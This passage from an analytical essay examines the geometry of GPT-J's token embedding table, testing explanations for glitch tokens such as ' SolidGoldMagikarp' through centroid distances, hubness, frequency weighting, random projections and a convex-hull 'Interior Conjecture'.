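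The radii fit the formula. With a centroid 1.718 from the origin and a typical distance of 1.003 from the centroid, the norm should be √(1.718² + 1.003²), or 1.99. But this agreement is weaker evidence for a normal distribution than it looks. For any set of points, the average squared norm equals the squared norm of the centroid plus the average squared distance from it, so only the thinness of the shells tests the single-cloud model.

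The model is only partly right on that test. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.011 for the distances from the centroid, which would put 95 percent of tokens between about 0.98 and 1.02. Watkins counted about 1,000 tokens closer than 0.9 and about 500 farther than 1.1, where a round normal cloud of 50,257 points would have none. The closest token was at 0.06 and the farthest at about 1.3.

Part of the excess probably arises because the numbers in a real vector are not independent. Data often behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than they do. Radovanović and colleagues estimated about 55 effective dimensions for a set of film reviews, each represented by a vector of 11,885 word counts. If GPT-J's table behaved like a cloud with about 240 dimensions, roughly 3 percent of tokens would fall outside the limits, as they do. But a token at 0.06 would still be some twenty standard deviations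 closer to the centroid than average, so a single cloud explains the shells but not the innermost tokens.

A similar calculation shows that independent noise can explain another of Watkins's findings without any repulsion between tokens. He measured the distances between ten million random pairs of tokens and found them so uniform that he suspected a kind of repulsion. Two independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so the distance between two ordinary tokens should be about √2 times their distance from the centroid, here 1.42, with little variation.

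Another reader argued that raw distances are not very informative because GPT-J applies layer normalisation before its layers use a vector. This step subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and rescales the result to a standard length, so the layer's output depends on the vector's direction and mostly not on its length. The objection is sound for norms, but the innermost tokens would still stand out. An ordinary token's vector makes an angle of about 30 degrees with the centroid's (its cosine is 1.718/1.99), while a vector that ends 0.06 from the centroid can be at most 2 degrees away from it. After both are rescaled, the second vector's direction is still in the middle of the other tokens' directions.

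### Near the centroid, far from the origin

The innermost tokens in GPT-J are not near the origin. A vector 0.06 from the centroid must have a norm between 1.66 and 1.78, compared with about 2 for an ordinary token. Watkins gives 1.74 as the lowest norm among the tokens at unusual distances, so the innermost tokens are probably among the shortest vectors in the table, though still 87 percent as long as a typical one. Rumbelow and Watkins's first guess, that the strings had the smallest norms, may therefore have been nearly right for GPT-J.

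This rules out the simplest account of an untied input table, in which absent tokens keep or lose their random starting values and sit near a centroid that is itself near the origin. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that the tokens nearest the centroid were those that training had moved least. Watkins at first rejected the idea because the weird tokens appeared at all distances, but *Mapping the semantic void* reports a later consensus in favour of something like it. The measured distances are evidence against the idea, at least if the starting vectors point in random directions. A random vector of length s is nearly at right angles to the centroid, so its distance from the centroid is about √(s² + 1.718²). That is at least 1.718, which is farther than any token Watkins found.

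Both posts almost certainly measured GPT-J's input embeddings, although neither names the table. Watkins wrote artificial vectors into what he calls the embeddings tensor and then asked GPT-J to define them. That works only with input embeddings, because changing an output embedding alters a token's score, not the model's input. His mean distance of 1.003 also matches the figure from the earlier measurements, which suggests that both used the same table. If so, the measurements can't be explained by what happens in the output table, where updates shared by all tokens that are never the correct next token can move them far from the origin together.

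An input vector that gets no gradient might still move if the model adds the same vector, such as a learned bias, to every input vector. In *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, Xiao pointed out that the original GPT-J code implements the input embedding as a linear layer, which includes a bias by default, while the Hugging Face version uses a table without one. Xiao asked whether this was a mistake in the conversion.

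With a bias b, the model reads

x_i = b + w_i

for token i, where w_i is the token's own row. Every token in every batch contributes to the gradient of b, so training moves it even though an absent token's row gets no gradient. Weight decay can meanwhile shrink that row to almost nothing. If someone later folded the bias into the table by adding b to every row, absent tokens would all lie close to b. The centroid would be close to b as well, provided the trained rows roughly cancel out, which is plausible because the bias can take over whatever they have in common. A distance of 0.06 across 4,096 dimensions is less than 0.001 per number, about what one would expect from the remains of a random start.

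This account fits all the measurements, but Xiao's question alone does not establish it. The conversion might have dropped the bias instead of folding it in, and then something else must explain the centroid's position. Comparing the bias in the original weights with the centroid of the converted table would show whether the account is correct. The distances of GPT-J's 143 dummy tokens might also show this, because those tokens should lie as close to the centroid as any others. However, Rumbelow and Watkins removed them from their GPT-J lists and did not give their distances.

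In GPT2-small, the token nearest the centroid is 1.54 away, or 45 percent of the mean distance, compared with 6 percent in GPT-J. The tokens closest to the centroid are therefore in the very middle of GPT-J's embedding cloud but only at the inner edge of GPT2-small's.

### Why the same tokens appeared in every list

In Rumbelow and Watkins's cluster search, the same few tokens were nearest to the means of many clusters. A reader pointed out that this is a known effect called hubness.

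Radovanović and colleagues identify hubs by listing each point's k nearest neighbours and counting how many of these lists each point appears in. The average count is always k, but some points, called hubs, can appear in far more lists than others. They drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and set k to 5. In three dimensions, the counts were close to what chance would produce, and their correlation with distance from the mean was only −0.05. In 100 dimensions, the correlation was −0.87, so the hubs were mostly the points closest to the mean. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 19.2 in 100.

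This happens because a point near the centroid is closer to other points. A token at distance δ from the centroid is about √(δ² + r²) from an ordinary token at distance r. For GPT-J, this gives a distance of 1.42 between two ordinary tokens, but only 1.005 between an ordinary token and one that is 0.06 from the centroid. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this advantage grows with the number of dimensions when a point at the expected distance from the centroid is compared with one a fixed number of standard deviations closer.

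Let a be the distance from a cluster's mean to the overall centroid. An ordinary member of the cluster, at distance r from the centroid, is about √(r² − a²) from the cluster's mean. If r is 1 and a is 0.6, that distance is about 0.8, while a token at the overall centroid is only 0.6 from the cluster's mean. The token at the centroid is closer than ordinary members to the mean of every cluster for which a² is less than half of r².

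The token might not belong to any of these clusters, because k-means assigns each token to the nearest mean, and another cluster's mean may be closer to the centroid. The weird tokens tended to fall into a few clusters of their own.

Lists of nearest neighbours can also mislead. When asked to repeat weird tokens, GPT-3 kept producing fragments such as " newcom", "senal" and "slaught", so Watkins and Rumbelow looked up the fragments' nearest neighbours by cosine distance in the three models whose embedding tables they had. The lists were full of weird tokens, but so were the lists for almost any other token they tried, so this was not evidence of a connection. Cosine distance can also produce hubs when the cloud of embeddings is off-centre. The figures for GPT-J imply a cosine similarity of about 0.75 between two ordinary tokens and about 0.86 between an ordinary token and one at the centroid.

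One sceptical reader thought hubness might fully explain the discovery. Hubness does explain the lists, but only if some tokens are already central. Random variation alone would make a hub of a token two standard deviations closer to the centroid than average, which in 4,096 dimensions means about 2 percent closer. GPT-J's innermost token is 94 percent closer. In most of the 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, hubs also lay near the centres of their own clusters more than near the overall mean. The handful of strings that rank as nearest in many clusters at once are therefore more central than hubness normally requires.

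The same research also found that points in many dimensions almost never fall near the mean, so a hub is close to many other points and yet lies in a nearly empty region. By that standard, the tokens in the middle of GPT-J's table are outliers as much as the 500 beyond the outer limit. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, glitch tokens made up the vast majority of tokens with the most extreme distances from the centroid, small or large. This can be true only of the extremes at each end, since Watkins counted 1,500 tokens outside the main band and knew of fewer than 150 truly weird ones. It still suggests searching for unusually large distances as well as small ones.

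Points far from the mean, which Radovanović and colleagues call antihubs, appear in few or no nearest-neighbor lists. Rumbelow and Watkins's cluster search would probably have missed the weird tokens if they had run it only on GPT2-xl, where most of those tokens are far from the mean.

### A centroid that counts frequency

All these distances use a mean in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" counts as much as "the". Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that this is the wrong mean for most purposes. A row in an embedding table stands for every occurrence of a word, and words differ enormously in how often they occur. In large English texts "the" makes up about 5.9 percent of all words and "isotropy" about 0.0000035 percent. They therefore weight each vector w_i by its word's frequency p_i:

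weighted centroid = Σ p_i w_i

The two means can be far apart because common and rare words tend to occupy different regions. When Yokoi and colleagues sampled words uniformly from a vocabulary, they got mostly rare words such as "rubato", "monocyte" and "hexahedron", so the unweighted centroid is effectively the centre of the rare words.

A vocabulary of four tokens, with invented vectors and frequencies, shows what the choice does to a ranking.

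| Token | Share of text | Vector | Distance from unweighted centroid (5, 5) | Distance from weighted centroid (8.4, 5.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 90% | (9, 5) | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| " river" | 6% | (3, 8) | 3.61 | 6.15 |
| " stone" | 4% | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| " TheNitrome" | 0% | (5, 5) | 0 | 3.40 |

The unused token " TheNitrome" is nearest the unweighted centroid, and " the" is farthest from it. Weighting moves the centroid most of the way to " the", which becomes the nearest token. " TheNitrome" is then second, still nearer than the two moderately rare words.

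Something similar should happen in a real embedding table. If the weighted centroid is a distance D from the unweighted one, in a direction roughly at right angles to the rare tokens' offsets, then an unused token at the unweighted centroid is D from the weighted one, and an ordinary rare token with an offset of length r is about √(r² + D²) from it. The unused token is still closer than ordinary rare tokens, but common tokens near the weighted centroid are now closer than it is. A search for under-trained tokens near the centroid therefore works better with the unweighted mean, in models where it works at all.

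Yokoi and colleagues aimed instead to make vectors reflect meaning better. They tested GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, by comparing similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. Subtracting the unweighted centroid lowered GloVe's score from 46.2 to 45.2, while subtracting the frequency-weighted centroid raised it to 52.3. Word2vec's score fell from 57.0 to 55.9 with the unweighted centroid and rose to 58.8 with the weighted one. The weighted centroid seems to be the better reference point for meaning, but these results don't show which centroid is better for finding rare tokens, and they come from word vectors rather than the embedding tables of language models.

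Weighting does help such a search in one way, because a token that never occurs has zero weight and cannot pull the centroid towards itself. Without weighting, the pull is still small unless the tokens are very far out. Inner tokens make up about 2 percent of GPT-J's vocabulary, and a group of that size moves the unweighted centroid by 2 percent of the distance between the group and the rest. Outsiders rarely know the token counts for a model's training data, but counts from another large body of text should work nearly as well, because the most common tokens account for most of the weight and are much the same from one to another. Yokoi and colleagues got consistent results with word frequencies from several sources.

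## How much can a random projection show?

A token's distance from the centroid reduces thousands of coordinates to one number. A random projection also reduces them to one number, or a few, but without choosing a reference point. Projecting a token vector x onto a line through the origin gives its position on the line, u · x, where u is a vector of length 1 along the line. The line is random if u is equally likely to point in any direction. For GPT-J, projecting onto one line turns a 50,257 × 4,096 table into a list of 50,257 positions, and projecting onto k lines gives k positions per token.

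The toy vocabulary from the first section shows how much information a projection onto a single line can lose. The table projects the vocabulary's three tokens and their centroid, (4, 3), onto two perpendicular lines.

| Point | Distance from centroid | Position along (0.6, 0.8) | Position along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat | 1.41 | 5 | 0 |
| cat | 5 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| at | 5 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
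| centroid | 0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

On the second line, "at" lands exactly on the centroid, although no token is farther from it in the plane. Projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so a token that lands far from the centroid's position must be far from the centroid, but one that lands close may still be far away.

One use of such a list is to look at all the positions together, usually in a histogram, for a spike or a separate bump. The other is to find the token farthest along the line, which is "cat" in both columns. A language model does the second calculation, with the final state in place of u, whenever it picks its top-scoring next token. An off-centre cloud affects neither use, because moving the whole cloud adds the same number to every position.

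### One line

Suppose a token is at distance r from the centroid in a space of d dimensions. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. Since u has no preferred direction, the token's offset from the centroid might as well lie along the first axis, and then its projected length is r times u's first coordinate. The mean square of the projected offset is therefore r²/d, and its typical size, or spread, is

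r / √d

GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions, so √d is 64. An ordinary token, at a distance of about 1.00, has a spread of 0.0157, while the innermost token, at 0.06, has a spread of about 0.001.

If the ordinary tokens are isotropic noise, scattered equally in all directions around the centroid, their positions on any one line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0157. A group of tokens 0.06 from the centroid lands in a narrow band in the middle of this curve, but about 5 percent of the ordinary tokens, some 2,400, also land within 0.001 of the middle.

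If the tight group had 100 members, about 68 would be in that band with the 2,400 ordinary tokens. The number of ordinary tokens there varies by about 50 from line to line, so nobody would notice the extra 68. With 1,000 members, the histogram would have a clear spike, but more than three-quarters of the tokens in it would be ordinary. GPT-J has about 1,000 tokens closer than 0.9, but most of them are probably much farther out than 0.06, which would make any spike lower and wider.

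### Why most lines look the same

The bell curve does not depend on the noise being normally distributed. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that most projections of high-dimensional data approximately follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) if nearly all the vectors have about the same length and nearly all pairs of them are close to perpendicular.

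Under these conditions, the positions of all the vectors on one random line look like independent draws from a single bell curve, whatever the shape of the original cloud. Over all possible lines, the position of a single vector follows a bell curve whose width depends on the vector's length, so vectors of equal length have curves of equal width. If two vectors are at right angles, their positions are almost independent.

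GPT-J's tokens roughly satisfy both conditions once the centroid is subtracted. According to *Mapping the semantic void II*, 95 percent of them lie at a distance between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, and two tokens are typically about 1.42 apart, which implies that their offsets from the centroid are nearly at right angles. The theorem still holds if a small fraction of the vectors break the conditions. A few hundred under-trained tokens are a small fraction of a vocabulary of 50,257, so a bell-shaped histogram is no evidence that they are absent.

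A cluster away from the centroid is just as hard to see. Suppose a cluster is 1.00 from the centroid, as never-correct tokens in an output table might be. On the line through the centroid and the cluster, the cluster lands 64 standard deviations from the middle of the ordinary tokens and is easy to see. On a random line, it typically lands about one standard deviation away, among many ordinary tokens. Only about one random line in 16,000 would put it more than four standard deviations out. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) treats the general problem and gives explicit bounds for a fixed number of points and dimensions. It includes a lower bound on the expected number of random directions needed to find one that looks clearly non-Gaussian.

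Statisticians therefore search for informative directions instead of relying on random ones, a practice called projection pursuit. Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, looks for the projection whose distribution differs most from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the data. He uses a mixture as the baseline because, under milder conditions than equal vector lengths, most projections look like several bell curves of different widths laid over one another. A tight group inside a wider cloud produces this pattern, with a narrow curve on top of a broad one, so random projections can reveal a dense core if it is large enough. They rarely reveal a cluster off to one side.

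Real embeddings are not isotropic noise. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that tokens often have similar relative orientations in different language models, which would not happen if each model scattered its tokens independently. The spread of r/√d for a single token over many lines still holds, because it comes from the randomness of the line and not from the shape of the cloud. The spread of the whole vocabulary on one line does depend on the shape, and is larger along directions where the tokens vary more. The previous section estimated that distances in GPT-J vary about as much as in a cloud of 240 dimensions, where the vocabulary's spread would differ by only about 5 percent from one random line to the next.

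### Many lines

An ordinary token that lands in the middle of one line will usually land elsewhere on the next, while a token near the centroid lands in the middle every time. Averaging over lines should therefore separate them. Since the mean square of the projected offset is r²/d, multiplying the average square over k random lines by d gives an estimate of the squared distance:

r² ≈ (d/k) × [(u₁ · (x − m))² + … + (u_k · (x − m))²]

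where m is the centroid. Each squared term behaves like the square of a normally distributed number, whose standard deviation is √2 times its mean. Averaging k independent terms divides this by √k, so the relative error of the estimate is about √(2/k). That is 141 percent for one line, 45 percent for ten, 14 percent for a hundred and 4.5 percent for a thousand.

Ten lines are enough to find GPT-J's innermost tokens. A token at 0.06 gets an estimated distance below 0.11 in all but about one case in 5,000, and the chance that any of the 50,257 ordinary tokens gets an estimate that low is about one in 3,000. An error of 45 percent hardly matters when the distances differ this much. Telling a token at 0.9 from one at 1.0 is much harder because their squared distances differ by only 19 percent, and keeping random errors well below that would take many hundreds of lines.

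The centroid has to be subtracted first. Otherwise the average estimates a token's distance from the origin. In GPT-J, that distance is not much shorter for the tokens nearest the centroid than for ordinary ones, so telling them apart would take hundreds of random lines.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The distances between tokens also survive projection onto enough random lines. This is the content of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, named after the two mathematicians who proved it in 1984. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with exact constants. For any n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

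k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The number of original dimensions does not appear in the formula. The map projects onto k random perpendicular directions, then multiplies by √(d/k) to restore the lost length.

For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, ln n is 10.82 and the numerator is 43.3. With ε = 0.2, the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733, so k is about 2,500.

| Allowed error in squared distances | Resulting error in distances | Dimensions that suffice |
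|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5% to +5% | 9,279 |
| 20% | −11% to +10% | about 2,500 |
| 50% | −29% to +22% | 520 |

The first row is useless for GPT-J, whose embedding table has only 4,096 dimensions and already contains the exact distances. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the formula reduces the number of dimensions only if errors of about 40 percent in squared distance are acceptable.

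These numbers of dimensions are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. With 2,500 lines, the typical error for one pair of tokens is under 3 percent. The lemma requires many more lines because it limits the error for every one of the 1.26 billion pairs. Dasgupta and Gupta show that any one pair has at most a 2/n² chance of too large an error. Adding these chances over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs shows that the chance of at least one such error is at most 1 − 1/n. A random projection therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 1/n, which is enough to prove that a suitable map exists and to find one by repeated tries.

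Their proof also contains a sharper inequality that takes the original dimension into account. Applied to 4,096 dimensions, it shows that 1,500 random directions keep every squared distance within 20 percent with a probability of at least 80 percent. Little improvement is possible for some other sets of points, because *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2016) proves that they need a number of dimensions proportional to ln n / ε², whatever map one uses. There is no evidence that token embeddings are among these sets.

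Random projection is useful when a calculation uses the same vectors many times. For example, *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, a 2026 paper on the vectors inside a model's layers, projects these vectors onto 64 random perpendicular directions so that repeated estimates of their covariance take less computation and are numerically more stable. Sixty-four is far below what the lemma requires for any large set, and the error for a single squared distance would be about 18 percent. But the projection only has to rank the layers correctly, and the ranking stayed stable with more dimensions and with the full vectors.

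Finding tokens near the centroid requires only 50,257 distances. Computing each one exactly takes 4,096 subtractions and multiplications, about as much work as projecting the token onto a single line, so using ten lines takes roughly ten times as much computation and gives a less accurate answer. Using 4,096 perpendicular lines would give the exact distance by Pythagoras' theorem, but that projection only rotates the cloud. Averaged projections also have the same weaknesses as centroid distance. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that the weird tokens in GPT2-xl tend to be as far from the centroid as possible, so both methods would put them at the wrong end of the list.

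### The tokens nearest a random vector

Averaging uses every token's position on every line. The second use of a projection keeps only the tokens at the far end, which can seem to share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent one. In his informal notes, *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher drew random vectors in GPT-2-large's 1,280-dimensional embedding space and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each.

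One random vector gave a list that included "Shelter", "wired", "Kor" and "Maul". Another gave a list that included "Columb", "1900", "female", "alt" and "lvl", where the cosine similarity between "female" and "alt" was only 0.06. A third list was mostly verbs, such as "determines", "distinguishes", "emphasizes" and "consists". Marks estimated that perhaps 20 percent of random vectors gave a list like the third, with many related tokens, and that the others mostly gave a hodgepodge.

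These "nearest" tokens are hardly near the random vector. If the tokens' directions were spread evenly, their cosine similarities to a random vector would have a standard deviation of 1/√1,280, or 0.028. The highest of about 50,000 such values would typically be 0.12, which is an angle of 83 degrees. Two tokens can both have a similarity of 0.1 to the same vector without resembling each other, because their components along that vector add only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, to the similarity between them.

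In his own tentative explanation, Marks divides the vocabulary into groups of related tokens. On a random line, each group should be spread nearly as widely as the whole vocabulary, and the groups' averages should lie close together. The tokens at the far end would then come from many different groups. The lists of verbs suggest that some groups are tight enough, or far enough from the others, to be exceptions.

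A single list of this kind is therefore mostly chance, and we learn little about a token from seeing it at the top. We learn more if a token never comes first over many random lines. Under the isotropic assumption, the farthest of 50,257 ordinary tokens on a random line in GPT-J would typically be about 0.067 from the centroid's position on that line. A token whose full distance from the centroid is 0.06 can't get that far, even on a line that points straight at it. It should almost never come first, whereas an ordinary token should do so about once in 50,000 lines.

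## Does the random-direction test separate rare tokens from common ones?

Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reported that GPT models could not repeat some tokens, which it called "unspeakable", and that many of these tokens were near the centroid of the vocabulary. In February 2023, soon after the post was published, a reader suggested that the models could not repeat these tokens because their vectors are interior points of the convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains all the token vectors. In a plane, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins, and the interior points are the pins that the band does not touch.

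He called this the Interior Conjecture. To test it, he drew 3 million random directions in GPT-J's embedding space and recorded which token had the largest dot product with each direction.

### An interior point never comes first

Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the other points. If e₀ is the vector in question and e₁ to e_n are the others, then

e₀ = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a_n e_n

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with a final state h gives

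h · e₀ = a₁(h · e₁) + a₂(h · e₂) + … + a_n(h · e_n)

The logit of the first token is therefore the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If e₀ is in the interior of the hull and h is nonzero, the first token can't tie for the largest logit either. A point a short distance from e₀ in the direction of h is still inside the hull and has a larger dot product with h than e₀ does. Some token's dot product with h must be at least as large as that point's, and so larger than e₀'s.

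Five points in a plane show this. A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, and P lies inside it, at ⅜A + ⅜B + ⅛C + ⅛D. The table gives each point's dot product with four directions.

| Direction | A (4, 0) | B (0, 4) | C (−4, 0) | D (0, −4) | P (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 8 | −4 | −8 | 3 |
| (−1, −3) | −4 | −12 | 4 | 12 | −4 |

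The second direction points straight at P, yet A and B are both ahead of it.

*Stolen Probability* (2020) contains an earlier theorem to the same effect, that an interior word never gets a higher probability than every word on the hull. The model can still output such a word. If the final state is (0.1, 0.1), the softmax gives P a probability of 22 percent and A and B 27 percent each, so a model that samples its next token from these probabilities would often pick P. The theorem rules out P only at temperature zero. But no final state can bring P's probability close to 1, as *Stolen Probability* illustrates with a similar two-dimensional drawing.

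The proof also assumes that a logit is just a dot product. GPT-J adds a learned bias for each token, and a large enough bias can give an interior token the highest logit. With the final state (1, 1), P would need a bias more than 2 higher than those of A and B. Training lowers the bias of a token that is never correct, so this exception matters little for under-trained tokens, but it could matter for very common ones.

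### Three million directions

The experimenter tried to test the conjecture directly by computing the hull and seeing which tokens were inside, but the standard scientific software library used could not handle vectors of this size. Random directions offered an indirect test. An interior token never comes first in any direction, while a token at a corner of the hull comes first for some range of directions, so drawing enough random directions will eventually find it.

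He used 50,257 token vectors from GPT-J, each with 4,096 numbers, and drew every number of each direction vector from a standard normal distribution, which makes all directions equally likely. He then repeated the test with 50,257 random vectors, drawn the same way as the directions, in place of the token vectors. He thought these random vectors would resemble the model's embeddings before training.

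| | GPT-J's tokens | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average count | 60 | 60 |
| Lowest count | 0 | 16 |
| Highest count | 1,760 | 146 |
| Vectors that never came first | 510 | 0 |

The averages are equal because 3 million first places are shared among 50,257 vectors in both cases. If every token were equally likely to come first, the probability that a given token never did would be about 1 in 10²⁶, so chance cannot explain the 510 zeros.

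Even the control has a wider range than the roughly 30 to 95 that equal chances would give, because random vectors differ slightly in length. In 4,096 dimensions their lengths vary by about 1.1 percent, and a vector 1 percent longer than the rest comes first about a fifth more often. The longest of 50,257 such vectors should be nearly 5 percent longer than average and come first more than twice as often as a typical one. With the usual random variation in counts, this gives about the range he observed. The test is therefore very sensitive to length, or more exactly to distance from the centroid.

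The experimenter found no meaning in the ten tokens with the highest counts, which included "gif", "kids", some apparently random characters and some accented capital vowels. At least two of these vowels, "Ì" and "Ö", stand for single bytes, which the vocabulary file displays as accented letters. They are entries 136 and 146 of the vocabulary, where GPT-2's tokenizer keeps its single bytes. According to the byte order in the tokenizer code of LiBai, a library for training large models, they are the bytes 0xCC and 0xD6. In UTF-8, each is the first byte of a two-byte character, such as a combining accent or a Hebrew vowel point.

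### Half of the zeros are at the start of the vocabulary

Of the 133 weird tokens, 85 had a count of zero, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". As a detector of weird tokens, the test has a recall of 64 percent (it finds 85 of the 133) and a precision of 17 percent (85 of the 510 tokens it finds are weird). A random selection of 510 tokens would contain one or two weird tokens.

The other 48 weird tokens came first at least once. A token that comes first even once cannot be an interior point of the table tested, so the conjecture is false for these 48, as the experimenter acknowledged.

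The test's low precision against this list matters because many of the other 425 tokens are plainly not rare. The experimenter noticed that 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are the digits, letters and punctuation marks of an American keyboard, had zero counts. That is a higher rate than among the weird tokens. Some of the 425 could still be under-trained, since the list omits any under-trained token that ChatGPT or GPT-3 happened to repeat.

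The pattern extends beyond the single characters. Counting the indices in the published list shows that 250 of the 510 tokens are among the first thousand entries in the vocabulary.

| Entries | What they are | Number of entries | Zero counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–92 | Keyboard characters | 93 | 72 | 77% |
| 93–255 | Other single bytes | 163 | 24 | 15% |
| 256–999 | Earliest merges | 744 | 154 | 21% |
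| 1,000–50,256 | All later entries | 49,257 | 260 | 0.5% |

The third row holds BPE's first merges, which joined the most frequent pairs in the tokenizer's training text. An exercise notebook from Calvin University shows that " the" is entry 262, " and" 290, " that" 326 and " was" 373. A few early merges may be fragments left over from building longer tokens, but most entries in this range are among the most common strings in English.

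The 24 tokens in the second row are harder to judge. That range includes the line break, entry 198, which is one of the most common tokens. It also includes the thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 (0xC0, 0xC1 and 0xF5 to 0xFF) and the control characters that Rumbelow and Watkins found.

If the 72 keyboard characters and the 154 early merges are all well trained, then at most 284 of the 510 tokens, or 56 percent, can be under-trained. Dropping every index below 1,000 would leave 260 tokens, and at most a third of them would be on the list of weird tokens. This filter would help in practice, but it relies on BPE giving common tokens low indices, not on the positions of the vectors. The random-direction test by itself picks out a mixture of tokens that almost never appeared in training and tokens that appeared constantly.

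### What a zero count establishes

A count of zero limits how often a token comes first but does not show that it never can. If a token comes first with probability p on each random direction, it has a zero count after 3 million draws with probability (1 − p)^3,000,000. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / 3,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000

A token with a chance above one in a million would thus have appeared at least once in 95 percent of such experiments. The average token's chance is one in 50,257, about twenty times as high. Ten times as many draws would lower the limit to one in ten million, but no number of draws would lower it to zero.

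A point can be a corner of the hull and still rarely come first. Suppose we move P in the toy example from (1, 1) to (2.1, 2.1), just outside the line from A to B. P is now a corner, but it comes first only for directions within a 5.7-degree range, or 1.6 percent of the circle. It would have a count of zero in one out of five experiments with 100 random directions.

The problem is far worse with thousands of dimensions. Assume again that GPT-J's tokens are isotropic noise. To come first on a random line, a token has to land roughly 4.1 ordinary spreads from the centroid's position, and an ordinary token has about a one in 50,000 chance of doing so. A token at 80 percent of the ordinary distance has a spread only 80 percent as large, so it has to land 5.1 of its own spreads away, and the chance of that is about one in six million. Using the full distribution of first places in this calculation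 gives the following estimates.

| Distance from centroid, relative to an ordinary token | Expected count in 3 million draws | Chance of a zero count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 1.0 | 60 | Practically none |
| 1.1 | 260 | Practically none |
| 1.2 | 840 | Practically none |
| 1.3 | 2,100 | Practically none |

These estimates match Watkins's measurements in GPT-J surprisingly well. The highest count in the experiment, 1,760, corresponds to a distance of about 1.28, and the farthest token he found was at about 1.3. He also counted about 1,000 tokens closer than 0.9. If half of those are closer than about 0.8, they would account for the 510 zeros.

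The random-direction test is mostly an indirect way of measuring distance from the centroid, with a cutoff near 0.8. It took about 600 trillion multiplications, about 3 million times as many as computing every token's distance exactly.

Under the same assumption, a zero count is weak evidence that a token lies inside the hull. The other tokens typically reach about 0.067 from the centroid along a random line, so any token farther out than that should come first on the line that points straight at it, which makes it a corner of the hull. If the cloud behaves as though it had only 240 dimensions, the others reach about 0.28. A token at a distance of 0.5 would be a corner in either case, yet even billions of random draws would almost certainly miss it.

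So most of the 510 tokens could be corners. Programs can determine exactly whether a token is a corner, and *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports a check of two transformer language models that found every word could come first.

### Input or output vectors

The conjecture connects to unspeakable tokens only through the output embeddings. The experimenter described his data as GPT-J's token embeddings, without specifying input or output. His proof starts from the formula in the original GPT paper, which uses one matrix for both, but GPT-J has separate matrices, as its configuration file on Hugging Face confirms.

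The agreement with Watkins's distances is evidence for the input table, since his measurements almost certainly come from there, but the output vectors might have a similar range of distances.

The experimenter says in a footnote that GPT-J's 143 dummy tokens never came up in the evaluation. If he included their rows, this is striking, because 143 ordinary tokens would together have come first about 8,500 times. It would mean that tokens which certainly never occurred in training are all well inside the cloud, as expected if the conversion of GPT-J's weights added a learned input bias to every row. But he may have left the extra rows out, since he also described the table as having 50,257 tokens.

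If he did use the input table, the experiment does not directly test which tokens GPT-J can output, because a token could be in the very middle of the input table and at a corner of the hull in the output table. The 85 zeros among the weird tokens would still show where training leaves rare tokens' input vectors, but they would not explain why a model fails to repeat those tokens.

### Why common tokens can have zero counts

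The experimenter offered an explanation for the keyboard characters, which he called irresponsible speculation. The tokenizer groups characters wherever it can, so "word" becomes one token instead of four. A single letter is therefore almost never the correct next token, and he suggested that GPT-J's embeddings reflect this.

That may be true of some letters, but it's a poor explanation for the group as a whole. The full stop and the comma are among the 93 characters, and they are often the correct next token. Single digits and symbols are common too, especially in the program code and mathematics that make up a good part of GPT-J's training text. The explanation also doesn't cover the 154 early merges, since these are the strings into which the tokenizer groups characters. And it applies only to output vectors, because in an untied model, how often a token is the correct next one has no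 direct effect on its input vector.

A simpler possibility is that very common tokens are closer to the centroid than most tokens are. In the tied OLMo model discussed earlier, vector length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls for the most common tokens. If distances in GPT-J follow the same curve, a test that picks out short distances will return both the rarest and the most common tokens. Nobody seems to have checked this for GPT-J.

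Crowding could also contribute to the zeros. Tokens with nearly identical vectors land close together on every line, so they split the first places that one of them would get alone. If the 93 keyboard characters formed a tight clump at the ordinary distance, they would split about 60 first places, less than one each. A clump of ten tokens would average six each, so only large and very tight groups would have many zeros.

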